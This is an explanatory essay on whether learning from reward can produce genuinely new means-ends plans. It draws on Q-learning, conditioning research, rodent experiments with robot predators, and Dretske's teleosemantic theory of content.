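# Whether learning from reward can produce new means-ends plans

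## What does it mean for a plan to be new to a learner shaped by reward?

An animal or machine that learns from reward comes to repeat actions that have brought good results and drop those that have brought bad ones. An animal might learn in this way to approach food and, on separate occasions, to hide from predators. Then, for the first time, it sees food and a predator together. It could stay hidden until the predator leaves and then eat, but it has never been rewarded for doing that. Could a learner that learns only from rewards and punishments form this plan, or can it only repeat what has been rewarded before?

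A plan here is a means-ends plan, a course of action that the agent chooses because it represents that course as leading to something it wants. Behaviour can be useful without involving such a plan. An animal that hides out of fear and comes out because it is hungry may well end up fed, but it may not have hidden in order to get food.

### Reward, value and the update rule

In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies such learners, a reward is a number that represents how good or bad the immediate result of an action was. A meal might bring a positive reward and a wound a negative one. A learner's reward history is the record of which actions, in which situations, brought it reward or punishment. A policy is a rule, learned or innate, that assigns an action to each situation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's task as choosing the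 policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The value of a situation is the expected sum of rewards from that situation onwards, so it can differ from the immediate reward. For a thirsty animal, the path to a water hole offers nothing to drink but has a high value because it leads to water.

Most versions of the theory also discount rewards, meaning that a later reward counts for less than an earlier one. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a handbook chapter with the same title as Murphy's survey, multiplies each reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay after the first. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step counts for 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. With γ at 0.5 it counts for 2.5, and with γ at 0 only the very next reward matters. The animal in hiding postpones its meal, so if it discounted steeply enough, it would have little reason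 to wait even if it could foresee everything that waiting would bring.

The simplest learners keep one estimate for each pairing of a situation with an action, and correct that estimate after each step. Christopher Watkins introduced the best-known rule for doing so in 1989, under the name Q-learning:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the situation and a is the action the learner has just taken in it. Q(s,a) is the learner's estimate of the total discounted reward to come from taking a in s, and the arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the old estimate. The reward just received is r, the new situation is s′, and a′ stands for any action available there. "Max" selects the highest estimate among those actions. The step size α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets is the error, which is the new estimate based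 on r and s′ minus the old estimate.

Suppose an animal at the edge of a wood walks into a clearing. Its old estimate for walking there was 2. The walk takes some effort, so r is −1. In the clearing it sees food, and its best estimate there, for approaching the food, is 8. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, the bracket comes to −1 + 7.2 − 2 = 4.2, and the new estimate is 2 + 0.5 × 4.2 = 4.1. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* gives an equivalent form in which the new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the new evidence, here 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6.2 = 4.1. If nothing else changes, a second walk raises the estimate to 5.15, and further walks bring it ever closer to 6.2.

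The calculation changed only the entry for walking from the edge of the wood. The entry for hiding when a predator stands beside food keeps its starting value until the animal has hidden in that situation. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates settle on the correct values, given suitable step sizes, if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. This long-run guarantee does not ensure that the estimates are correct when the animal first meets a predator beside food.

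The number 4.1 also doesn't record that walking led to the clearing, or that the good thing there was food and not water. This is called model-free learning because the learner finds out from rewards how good each action is, without learning what each action leads to. A means-ends plan depends on that missing information. Some learners, such as neural networks, compute their estimates from features of the scene instead of storing them in a table. They will carry old estimates over to new scenes that resemble old ones, and may happen to do the right thing. But the rule still trains them only to estimate accurately how good each action is.

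### Two kinds of conditioning

Psychologists have long distinguished two ways in which animals learn from experience. In one, classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal that came before food. Similarly, an animal that has often heard an alarm call just before a hawk appeared will start for cover at the call. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, points out that this kind of learning does not require sensitivity to reward. An animal that could not tell good outcomes from bad could still learn that one event precedes another, and respond to the first as it already did to the second. Classical conditioning is very common, and even the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is capable of it.

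In instrumental conditioning, reward strengthens an action. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) describes experiments from the 1890s in which Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes with food in view outside. A cat would claw, bite and squeeze at everything until some movement happened to open the door. Over repeated trials, the useless movements dropped away and the cat got out faster. Thorndike's Law of Effect generalises this: good consequences strengthen an action in the situation where it occurred, and bad consequences weaken it. On Thorndike's account, the cat acquires a link from box to movement but does not learn that the movement opens the door. The Q-learning estimate also leaves out which outcome an action brings. Blaisdell reports that many later psychologists think animals do learn this, because some animals stop working for a food as soon as it loses its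 value for them.

Not everyone accepts that the two kinds of conditioning are distinct. A rat that presses a lever and gets food may have learned only that the feel of pressing predicts food, as a bell might. Godfrey-Smith grants that experiments often cannot separate the two descriptions, but he keeps the distinction for what seems a good reason. A rat that had learned only the prediction would expect food whenever the lever went down, but it would have no reason to push the lever, because prediction of this simple sort does not produce action.

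Through both kinds of conditioning, the animal that faces food and a predator together can learn which sounds and smells signal a predator, and it can acquire strong dispositions to hide from predators and to approach food. But nothing in its history has connected hiding with eating.

### How new is new?

The least demanding kind of new behaviour is novelty of circumstance, where an animal uses a known action in a new setting. For example, an animal that has always hidden from foxes among rocks now hides from one in reeds. This is enough for "novel behaviour" in the technical sense, which requires only that the agent does B to get outcome O in a circumstance where neither it nor its ancestors have found that B leads to O. The definition includes ancestors because natural selection can give an animal a policy that it never had to learn.

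Novelty of outcome is a stricter standard, which requires the animal to act for the sake of a result that the action has never produced in any circumstance. For example, an animal that has only ever swum to cool itself might swim to get away from a fire. Papineau, in *Human Minds*, calls such behaviour "strongly novel", again provided that no ancestor got the result that way either, and argues that conditioning can produce some of it.

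Waiting out the predator also has novelty of combination, meaning that the sequence serves two goals at once and its value comes only from how its parts fit together. Hiding forever would keep the animal safe but starve it, and approaching at once might get it the food but also get it eaten. It can get both food and safety by hiding first and then approaching at the right moment. Before this, the animal had been rewarded for hiding by safety and for approaching by food, but never for the two together. Waiting also fits Papineau's definition of the strongly novel, since the animal hides in order to eat and hiding has never brought it food. But that description leaves out how this case differs from the swimmer's, which needs only one new link, from swimming to escape. Here, hiding has to keep the animal safe while also helping it eat, and the animal has to stop hiding at a moment that only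 the whole plan determines.

A circumstance can be new to an observer but not to the learner. In reinforcement learning, a situation is the information available to the learner when it acts. If this animal registers only that a predator is near, and not that there is food, then today's scene is the same to it as last week's, and it hides as usual. A creature that distinguished every change in the light would meet a new circumstance at each moment, so novelty of circumstance would matter very little. Novelty of combination is less affected by this problem because it depends on relations among actions and goals rather than on how finely the learner divides up its surroundings.

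### Three meanings of "shaped by reward"

The claim that a learner is "shaped by reward" can mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

One claim is that reward is the only learning signal, so that every change in the learner results from some reward or punishment. Engineers can build a program that learns this way, but the claim is almost certainly false of animals, for which it is an idealisation. Classical conditioning counts against it, and so does a 1930 experiment by Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, which Blaisdell recounts. Rats ran a maze with fifteen choice points for ten trials without finding food at the end. They found food on the eleventh trial, and on the twelfth their errors fell sharply, to about the level of rats that had found food there from the beginning. The first group had evidently learned much of the layout with no food to reward them for it.

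A different claim is that reward selected the mechanism that now plans. Natural selection favoured eyes because of what they did in the past, and animals now use them to see things that no ancestor ever saw. Repeated rewards might likewise favour an internal mechanism that predicts the results of actions and compares them, and this mechanism might then produce a plan for a situation with no reward history. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that all adaptive improvement ultimately depends on trial and error. Dennett still allows for "Popperian" creatures, named after Karl Popper, which try out actions internally and discard the bad ones without performing them. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is a demanding ability, which people have and some mammals and birds may have.

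A plan can be new to a learner even if the learner was trained only by reward. Knowing that reward drove the changes in a learner doesn't tell us what those changes built. The argument that a system can only repeat rewarded actions because only reward trained it is therefore incomplete, since it must also show that training built nothing more than a tendency to repeat those actions.

The remaining claim, that reward fixed what the agent wants, concerns ends, and an agent could get all its ends from reward while finding new means to them. The claim also leaves open where rewards come from. According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), an engineer supplies them in artificial intelligence, while some theories trace them in organisms to bodily needs whose set points evolution established. Lecture slides by de Font Reaulx describe a tension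 in the notion of reward, which is supposed to be both a signal that updates the learner and is simple enough to be innate, and what the agent is trying to achieve. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that these need not coincide in trained networks, because reward alters a network's computations and the resulting goals need not include reward.

An experiment in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) makes this last claim more precise. Brown and Young rewarded 108 networks for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, 96 of them in two successive stages of training. They then placed each network in mazes that held two objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which it reached first. They gave every object a single score for each network, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice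 in about 90 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded, and shape tended to matter more than colour. Reward history therefore determined what these networks pursued, but the most recent reward was not enough to predict it. A network that heads for a favoured shape in an unfamiliar maze is pursuing an existing goal in a new setting, which is not in itself evidence that it has devised a new means.

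### Why only the first occasion counts

Suppose the animal does hide, the predator leaves, and the animal eats. From then on, ordinary reinforcement can strengthen hiding. Hiding has led to a situation where food is present without a predator and approaching has a high value, so the update rule raises the estimated value of hiding when food and predator are both present. After enough repetitions, a model-free learner will hide as dependably as any planner, without representing hiding as a way to get food. An observer who sees only this later behavior cannot tell the two apart. The later hiding may still be planned, but it doesn't require a plan. Whether the plan was new therefore depends on what produced the first performance, before any reward for it had arrived.

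Something has to cause that first performance, but it may not be reasoning. Godfrey-Smith, who takes the example from earlier work on primates, imagines an animal that sees the wind shake a branch and bring down fruit. An animal that learns only by trial and error might one day shake a branch at random, get fruit, and keep shaking branches. An animal with some grasp of cause and effect could shake the branch because it had watched the wind do so. The action is new for both animals, but only the second has worked out that it would bring down fruit. Alex Taylor and colleagues tested for this difference in 2014 with a puzzle box that could be solved by a similar step from watching to acting. Two-year-old children made that step. New Caledonian crows, which are known for using tools, did not, although they readily repeated actions that had earned them food.

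Seeing a single animal hide once and eat afterwards tells us little about whether it had a plan. It could have hidden by luck, out of fear, or because it inherited a policy from ancestors that faced the same problem. Its first success is evidence of a plan only to the extent that the circumstances make these other explanations unlikely.

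## Could an animal wait out a predator without planning to?

Whether it makes sense to hide until a predator leaves depends on how long the predator is likely to stay. Suppose food is worth 10, capture is worth −100 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. While the predator stands beside the food, the animal can go for the food, flee the area for good, or hide nearby where the predator can't reach it. Going for the food gives an even chance of a meal or capture, so its value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. Fleeing is worth 0. While the animal hides, the predator leaves with probability p = 0.2 at each step, so the average wait is five steps.

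Let W be the value of hiding, and let c be the cost of each step in hiding, such as the energy it takes to keep warm. The animal pays c now. One step later, with probability p, the predator has gone and the animal can take the food, worth R = 10. With probability 1 − p the predator is still there, and the animal again faces a prospect worth W. Both possibilities lie one step ahead, so γ multiplies both:

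W = −c + γ[pR + (1 − p)W]

Collecting the terms in W gives

W = (γpR − c)/(1 − γ(1 − p))

If hiding carries no penalty, W is 1.8/0.28, or about 6.4. If each step carries a penalty of 1, W is 0.8/0.28, or about 2.9. Either way, hiding is better than going or fleeing.

Hiding is worth more than fleeing whenever γpR is greater than c. With c at 1, p has to be above 1/9, or about 0.11, which means that the predator must stay for less than nine steps on average. The formula also implies that an animal that knows p for certain and has a reason to start waiting should never give up, because its situation is the same at every step. But suppose the animal is only 90 per cent sure that this predator leaves at the usual rate, and thinks that otherwise it will never leave. Each step that the predator stays makes it more likely that it will never leave. One more step of hiding is worthwhile only while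 the animal is at least 56 per cent sure that the predator leaves at the usual rate. After nine steps its confidence has fallen below that, so it should flee.

### What three learners would do

Three hypothetical learners have met food and predators, but never both at once. Each training trial ended after one choice, so a learner that hid or fled when there was food got nothing. For simplicity, hiding carries no penalty.

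One learner keeps a table of values, as in basic Q-learning. When food and a predator are both present, its estimates for each action are still at their starting value, such as 0, so it chooses at random. Hiding brings no immediate reward, so the estimates stay at 0 and the next choice is also random. If it takes the food once the predator has gone, it will wait out the predator by luck about one time in eleven.

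Another learner adds the values from its two kinds of training. Going was worth 10 when there was only food, and −50 when there was only a predator, which caught the animal half the time. The total is −40, but the correct value is −45, because an animal that gets caught doesn't also get the food. Fleeing and hiding each total 0, so any penalty for hiding would make the learner prefer fleeing.

This tie depends on a detail of the training. If the food had stayed in place after a step of hiding, the learner could have eaten it one step later, and Q-learning would have given hiding near food a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Adding the 0 for hiding from a predator gives a total of 9, so the learner would hide on the first occasion. It would also come out as soon as the predator left, because going would then be worth 10 and hiding only 9. A planner would do the same, but the learner's 9 is based on eating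 at the very next step, so it would hide just as readily from a predator that never left.

The last learner has a model of how its surroundings change. It has hidden from predators before, and although no food followed, it learned that they left on one step in five. It also knows that food stays where it is and that it can take food safely when no predator is near. It combines these separate facts to compute that hiding has a value of 6.4. This is model-based control, and it produces a means-ends plan because the learner chooses to hide as a way to get food. The calculation could still be wrong if predators stay longer once they have found a place where prey feeds.

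| Learner | Go | Flee | Hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of values | 0 (untrained) | 0 (untrained) | 0 (untrained) |
| Adds the two sets of values | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows how often predators leave | −45 | 0 | 6.4 |

### Fear first, hunger afterwards

A real animal could wait out the predator without computing any of these values. The sight of the predator frightens it, and fear makes it hide. When the predator leaves, the fear fades. The animal has been hungry all along, and now hunger is the stronger drive, so it walks over and eats. It behaves just like a planner, but it eats only because the food happens to be there when it stops being afraid.

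This two-drives explanation can even account for behaviour that looks like weighing the consequences of waiting. Suppose an animal hides for as long as its fear exceeds its hunger, and its fear is 8 when the predator leaves and halves at each step. With a hunger of 3 it comes out after two steps, and with a hunger of 5 after one. The hungrier animal waits less, as if it had considered that it might miss a meal. In *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites*, biologists simulated a heron attack on sticklebacks, and in one of two groups the starved fish came out of hiding sooner than the fed ones. Both explanations predict this, so the result doesn't help decide between them.

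Hiding for about the best length of time isn't evidence of planning either. Biologists model the optimal hiding time as a balance between the risk of meeting the predator and what the animal loses by staying in the refuge. *Sea anemones modify their hiding time based on their commensal damselfish* applies this reasoning to anemones, which hide by withdrawing their tentacles and have no brain. An anemone can inherit a good policy for hiding without being able to work one out. An animal might also inherit a more elaborate policy, such as the best one in the model described in *Interrupting behaviour*. In that model, an animal in a refuge doesn't know whether a predator is outside, and it does best to go to the food if a predator is unlikely, rest if one is likely, and look around if it is unsure.

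In *Cognitive ethology*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett agrees with Daniel Dennett that anyone who attributes beliefs to an animal must be able to defend the claim against simpler "killjoy" explanations. He also thinks that explaining behavior by goals is justified when it reveals patterns that a mechanical explanation does not easily provide. For the hiding animal, this means finding changes in circumstances that would alter a plan without changing the animal's fear.

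Fred Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* offers a theory of what beliefs and desires are about and how they cause behaviour. *Content, intention, and explanation* argues that even if this theory works for individual pieces of behaviour, it has trouble with long sequences whose parts contribute to a single goal. Hiding and then eating could be such a sequence. But on the two-drives explanation, the animal does both without a goal that joins them, so the example only becomes a problem for Dretske once there is evidence that the animal hid in order to eat.

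### Four tests

Each of the following tests must use the first time the animal meets food and a predator together. Each step of hiding subtracts 1 from the reward, so the value of waiting starts at 2.9.

An experimenter could feed the animal beforehand. If a full stomach reduces the value of the food from 10 to 5, the value of waiting falls to about −0.4, and a planner should leave. A frightened animal should still hide, since feeding it doesn't make the predator less frightening. Psychologists use a similar method, outcome devaluation, to test whether a rat presses a lever for the sake of the food. The experimenter would need to measure whether the animal stays to wait, because under both explanations a fed animal should be slower to come out and eat. Even this wouldn't be decisive, since a hungry animal might stay simply because the food attracts it.

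A better test is to teach the animal somewhere else, with no food present, that this predator never leaves. The value of waiting is then −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, so a planner should flee. The lesson doesn't reduce the animal's hunger or the food's attraction, and an animal that hides out of fear should hide as before. The learner that added its values and got 9 would also keep hiding. A second group of animals would need to spend just as long near a predator that does leave, in case long exposure itself makes animals more or less afraid.

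The experimenter could also offer other food in a safe place. A planner should take a safe meal worth 4 now rather than wait for one worth 2.9. But if it had learned that the predator leaves on two steps in five, waiting would be worth about 5.7, and it should turn down the safe meal. Fear and hunger could send an animal to the safe food, but they wouldn't explain why its choice changed with how long predators usually stay.

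If one refuge is three steps farther from the food than another, hiding in the farther one delays the meal and reduces the value of waiting from 2.9 to about 1.1. A planner should therefore choose the nearer refuge if both are equally safe, but so might an animal that is merely drawn to food. A more informative test would offer two refuges at the same distance from the food, only one of which lets the animal see when the predator leaves.

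### Rats and robot predators

The best-known experiments on this conflict use robots. In *Amygdala regulates risk of predation in rats* (Choi and Kim, 2010), hungry rats spent five to seven days fetching food pellets from 25.4, 50.8 or 76.2 cm outside their nest. The researchers then introduced a robot that surged about 23 cm towards a rat as the rat approached the food. On the first encounter, every rat fled to the nest and froze.

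The rats were encountering the robot for the first time, which makes the experiment unusually relevant. But the robot stayed in the arena, so waiting for it to leave could not have given the rats a clear path to the food, and they had never had a chance to learn how long such a predator stays. The two-drives explanation predicts that the rats would flee and freeze, but a planner that had just discovered the danger might have done the same. The experiment did not include any of the four tests.

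A later review, *When scientific paradigms lead to tunnel vision*, reports that rats in this task normally wait for about 20 seconds at the edge of the arena before they set out. When Choi and Kim inactivated the amygdala, a brain region important for fear, the rats ignored the robot. This doesn't show that fear alone had been holding them back, because a planner also needs some signal that capture is bad. If fear supplies the −100 in the calculation, an animal without fear should go straight for the food whether or not it plans. The review also reports that later recordings from the amygdala don't fit the simple idea that its neurons detect a threat and then produce defensive behaviour.

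In *'Fearful-place' coding in the amygdala-hippocampal network*, four rats got the pellet on every attempt before the robot appeared and on only 3.6 per cent of attempts while it was there. They also took 5.5 seconds to reach the food instead of 2.7, because they paused on the way. The pauses could be a sign of conflict between fear and hunger, but they could also be good policy. *Leaving safety to visit a feeding site* uses a mathematical model to show that it is sometimes best for an animal to stop partway between its refuge and the food. Once the robot was gone, the rats' travel time fell to 3.0 seconds. They therefore responded to its absence, but the experimenters had decided when it would leave, and the rats had not had to wait for it.

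Jeong and Choi (2026), in *Population analyses reveal heterogenous encoding in the medial prefrontal cortex*, studied five rats that drank sugar water guarded by a robot with large claws. The robot struck either 3 or 6 seconds after a rat's first lick. Visits fell sharply in the first session with the robot, but by the third session the rats were licking as much as before. Over the sessions with the robot, they pulled back before the strike in about 65 per cent of trials and after it in the rest. They had learned to drink first and retreat afterwards, which is the reverse of waiting out a predator. Ordinary reinforcement would also produce their improvement over several sessions, so this experiment doesn't pass any of the first-occasion tests either.

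### Mice in a maze

Malcolm MacIver's group at Northwestern University gave mice a more realistic problem in *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity* (Lai, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024). Eight mice had to cross an obstacle-filled arena, 2.34 metres across, to get water while a robot hunted them. When a mouse was in view, the robot chased it. Otherwise, the robot searched places it could not see. If it came within 32 cm of a mouse, it fired two blasts of air. With the robot present, the mice paused near the entrance 2.8 times per trial, compared with 1.2 times after the experimenters removed it, and took longer and more varied routes.

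All eight mice sometimes did something that Lai and colleagues call baiting. A mouse let the robot see it, retreated to a safe place near the entrance and waited for the robot to come. Then the mouse ran past the robot along an open path to the water. The mice moved at about 68 cm per second and the robot at about 24, so they could easily outrun it. Baiting is even more impressive than waiting for a predator to leave, because the mouse appears to draw the predator away from where the mouse needs to go.

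A simpler explanation is that the mice retreated out of fear. The robot was programmed to chase any mouse it could see, so a frightened mouse that ran back to the entrance would draw the robot after it, intentionally or not, leaving the far side of the arena clear for the mouse to run to the water. Training lasted up to 22 days, so the mice also had many chances to learn that this sequence worked. A useful follow-up would be to reprogram the robot to stop following retreating mice. A mouse that was baiting the robot as part of a plan should stop once it learned of the change, while one that retreated out of fear should continue.

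Lai and colleagues also found that mice peeked around obstacles at the robot while keeping their bodies hidden. A planner would look before leaving cover if it needed to know whether the predator had gone. But the mice still peeked in the sessions after the robot had been removed, so the behaviour may be a general habit of caution.

Computer simulations can show whether planning would produce behaviour like this. In *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (2022), programs that planned by sampling possible futures evaded the robot about as well as two real mice. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, planning helped simulated prey most in moderately cluttered surroundings, like the arena that Lai and colleagues used. Natural selection may therefore have favoured planning in mice. But similar survival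 rates don't show that mice survive in the same way as the programs.

Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, made the reverse comparison, testing whether a learner with a model would wait. They trained a model-based program in a simulated version of the arena, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for being caught. Real mice waited near the start in about 27.7 per cent of runs. The program never waited in 1,000 runs, although it succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, close to the mice's 86 per cent. This made some sense because an 80 per cent chance of success made going at once worth roughly 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a perfectly safe route could be worth at most 1.

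Han and colleagues then made bad experiences count 200 times as much and penalised situations where the program's estimates for different actions varied widely. The new version waited in about 32.4 per cent of runs. Both versions had a model of their surroundings, so the difference in waiting came from how they treated danger and uncertainty. An animal may therefore wait just because it is more cautious than others, and one that never waits may still be able to plan.

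Brain recordings could give more direct evidence, for example if a hidden animal's brain represented the food and the route to it. *Dorsal hippocampus represents locations to avoid as well as locations to approach* describes recordings from rats that had to pass a robot to reach a feeder. Activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, represented both places to approach and places to avoid. But Lai and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree about whether such activity reflects thoughts about the future or memories of past journeys. The two are very hard to tell apart in an arena that never changes.

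### Hunger, other food and hiding places

Several other experiments come close to one of the four tests. In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, mice learned to collect drops of liquid food far from a shelter, and then met an artificial "monster" that charged at them with loud noise when they crossed an invisible line. Once the monster appeared, mice that had eaten beforehand collected almost no food, while hungry mice collected more. Feeding changed how much risk the mice would take, but hunger would affect how much food they collected even if they had no plan. A stricter test would record whether the fed mice still waited near the food.

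Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Predation risk reweights reward preference through coordinated amygdala-prelimbic dynamics*, let eight rats choose between a standard pellet and a chocolate one, which they preferred. When a robot began to surge at them as they approached the chocolate, they chose the standard pellet more often. The rats therefore passed the simplest form of the test of offering other food, since they took a safer meal instead of holding out for a better one. However, the robot sessions had a median of ten trials, which gave the rats time to learn from the attacks. *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice* compared mice's first and tenth responses to a looming shape overhead and found that rapid learning affected how they weighed reward against threat. The rats' later choices could reflect the same kind of learning. Waiting would also never have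 made the chocolate safe, so the experiment could not show whether the rats would have waited for it.

If an animal's hiding changes when an experimenter adds a second source of food, the experimenter cannot assume that the animal compared two plans. *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions* describes an experiment that placed food mice could not get at near food they could. This reduced the odds of food being left in risky places by 51 per cent and made no clear difference in safe places. The unreachable food made the mice bolder even though it added nothing to the value of any plan.

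In one experiment, the location of food affected where crayfish sheltered. Alexander and Moore (2025), in *Food for thought*, gave 166 crayfish a choice between a shelter with one opening and a less protective shelter with four. They put an edible water plant near one of the shelters and, in about half the trials, added water that smelled of largemouth bass, a predator. The crayfish spent more time in and near the better shelter at the upstream end, where the smell entered, only when the plant was upstream too. Alexander and Moore used each crayfish only once, so it could not have learned from earlier trials, although it might have met bass in the wild.

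This result partly passes the test of hiding places. Crayfish find food by smell, so one that was attracted to the plant and inclined to shelter would end up in a shelter near the plant without planning to. The smell of bass also lasted for the whole four hours of recording, so the crayfish had no sign that the danger had passed.

An animal that planned to wait would have to know that waiting can improve its chances. Monkeys seem able to learn this. According to *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, macaques that could move freely between food sources based their expectations partly on how a reward became more likely the longer they waited, and not only on how often they had been rewarded. There was no predator, and the monkeys learned about waiting in the same task in which they used it. To wait out a predator for the first time, an animal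 would have to use what it had learned about predators in one setting to get food in another.

None of these experiments included the most informative test, in which the animal learns elsewhere whether the predator leaves. The equipment already exists. One group of mice could meet a robot that always left after a few minutes, while another group met a robot that stayed until the experimenters took the mice out. Neither group would have food or water during these meetings. Both groups would then meet the robot beside water for the first time. If the mice that expected it to leave stayed to wait and the others fled, it would be hard to explain the difference by fear and hunger alone, provided both groups were equally afraid of the robot.

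## If reward history fixes what mental states are about, how can a new plan have content?

Suppose an experimenter runs the missing test, and the only animals that stay to wait are those that have learned elsewhere that the predator leaves. A natural explanation is that they hid because they wanted the food and expected to reach it once the predator had gone. This explanation relies on the content of the animals' mental states, which is what those states are about. But one influential family of theories holds that content depends on past natural selection or learning, and no such animal had hidden in order to eat before. Can these theories allow a new plan to have content, and can that content explain what the animal does?

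### Content from function

A theory of content has to explain how a mental state can be wrong. The simplest theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, can't do this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains. If a small fox makes someone think that there is a cat, then both cats and small foxes cause that thought. The theory therefore implies that the thought meant "there is a cat or a small fox" and was true. An animal could also never mistake a log for a predator, because its alarm would be correct whichever one caused it.

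Teleosemantics avoids this problem by explaining content in terms of function. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, and a damaged gland keeps that function even when it can't secrete any. On the usual view, it keeps the function because a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured parts of its kind. A mental state can also fail to perform its function. If selection favoured an animal's alarm state because it occurred when predators were near and made the animal hide, then the state represents a predator, and it is mistaken when a log sets it off. Several leading defenders of teleosemantics hold that learning can also give a state its function.

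### How learning gives a state its content

Dretske applied this idea to learning from reward in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He wanted to show that beliefs and desires help explain what people do, even if neuroscience can explain every movement of their muscles.

Dretske's account begins with a relation he calls indication. As Ludwig (1993) defines it in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, an internal state indicates a condition if the probability of that condition, given the state and certain fixed background circumstances, is one. Indication can't be wrong, because a state that sometimes occurs without the condition in those circumstances doesn't indicate it.

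Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain the next step with a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. Before training, some internal state of the rat, C, already indicates that the light is on, but it doesn't make the rat press. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. After enough rewards, C causes the pressing movement, M. Learning has recruited C to cause M because C indicates that the light is on, and this gives C the function of indicating it. C now represents the light as on, so the rat is mistaken if something produces C when the light is off.

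Dretske's account of desire also relies on reinforcement. He identifies a basic desire for a result with the tendency of an indicator to become linked to a movement when the movement brings that result. So the rat's desire is for food because food reinforces its pressing the bar. A belief doesn't produce the movement without a desire. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* gives the example of a trained rat that sees the bar but doesn't press it because it isn't hungry.

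Dretske distinguishes two kinds of cause to explain how beliefs and desires can matter when neurons produce all behavior. Lockery and Stich illustrate them with a garage door that opens on a hot afternoon. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. The heat was the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever explains why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the owner connected them to cool the house. In Dretske's later article *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

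In the rat, the light triggers the pressing, and neuroscientists could in principle trace every step from the eye to the paw. The structuring cause lies in the training, during which the internal state C came to control pressing because it indicated the light. Dretske holds that when we ask for an agent's reasons, we are always asking for a structuring cause.

Some evidence suggests that nervous systems select indicators in this way. Lockery and Stich describe experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Researchers paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail. That neuron then produced a stronger withdrawal, but a neuron whose activity they had not paired with the shock did not. This was classical conditioning, not learning from reward, but Lockery and Stich argue that the two are alike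 in the way that matters to Dretske, since both connect a particular indicator to a movement because of what it indicates.

### The novelty objection

Dretske's account works well for an animal that meets food and predators separately. One of its internal states indicates predators, and learning recruited it to cause hiding because hiding from predators kept the animal safe. Another indicates food, and learning recruited it to cause approach because approaching food led to a meal.

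When food and a predator appear together, the account can explain that the animal hides out of fear and later approaches the food out of hunger, but this is just the two-drives explanation. It doesn't explain how wanting the food could be a reason to hide, because no reward has ever connected the two.

This suggests a general argument against explaining a new action by the content of a plan:

1. The content of a mental state explains an action only if that content has already helped to shape how the state affects behaviour.
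2. When an animal acts on a plan for the first time, the content of the plan has not yet shaped anything.
3. So the content of the plan does not explain the action.

If the conclusion is right, something in the animal's brain can still make it wait, but the fact that its plan is about getting food is not why it waits. The problem is even worse for Dretske, because he thinks a state acquires its content when learning recruits it to control a movement. A plan that learning had never recruited would therefore have no content at all.

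### Must content shape behaviour before it can explain it?

Premise 1 follows from Dretske's view that reasons are structuring causes. But Ludwig argues that content can't be a structuring cause even of old behaviour. By the time the animal's predator state has the function of indicating predators, it already makes the animal hide, so the function can't explain how the state came to do this. The state came to cause hiding because it indicated predators during learning, before it represented anything. If Ludwig is right, Dretske's theory of content and premise 1 together imply that content never explains any action, old or new. In that case, if beliefs and desires ever explain behaviour, at least one of the theory and premise 1 must be false.

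Ludwig reports Dretske's response that we indirectly identify the real cause when we cite content. When we say that an animal hides because it represents a predator, we imply that its state used to indicate predators and came to control hiding for that reason. Ludwig asks why we shouldn't just mention the past indication. This objection seems too harsh, since a short description can usefully convey a long history. But Dretske's response doesn't help with a first-time plan, which has no such history of its own.

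Ludwig also asks us to imagine being convinced that a person has existed for only five minutes. We would still explain the person's actions by their reasons, even though they had no learning history. The philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman raises the same problem. Swampman is an exact copy of Davidson that forms by chance, and standard versions of teleosemantics imply that he has no beliefs or desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders reply that intuitions about such cases are unreliable, just as people might once have found it natural to think there could be water without H₂O. This reply is less convincing for the waiting animal, which could really exist and has a past. If a theory implied that the animal couldn't have a plan, we would have to stop explaining its behavior by its plan, as we ordinarily do.

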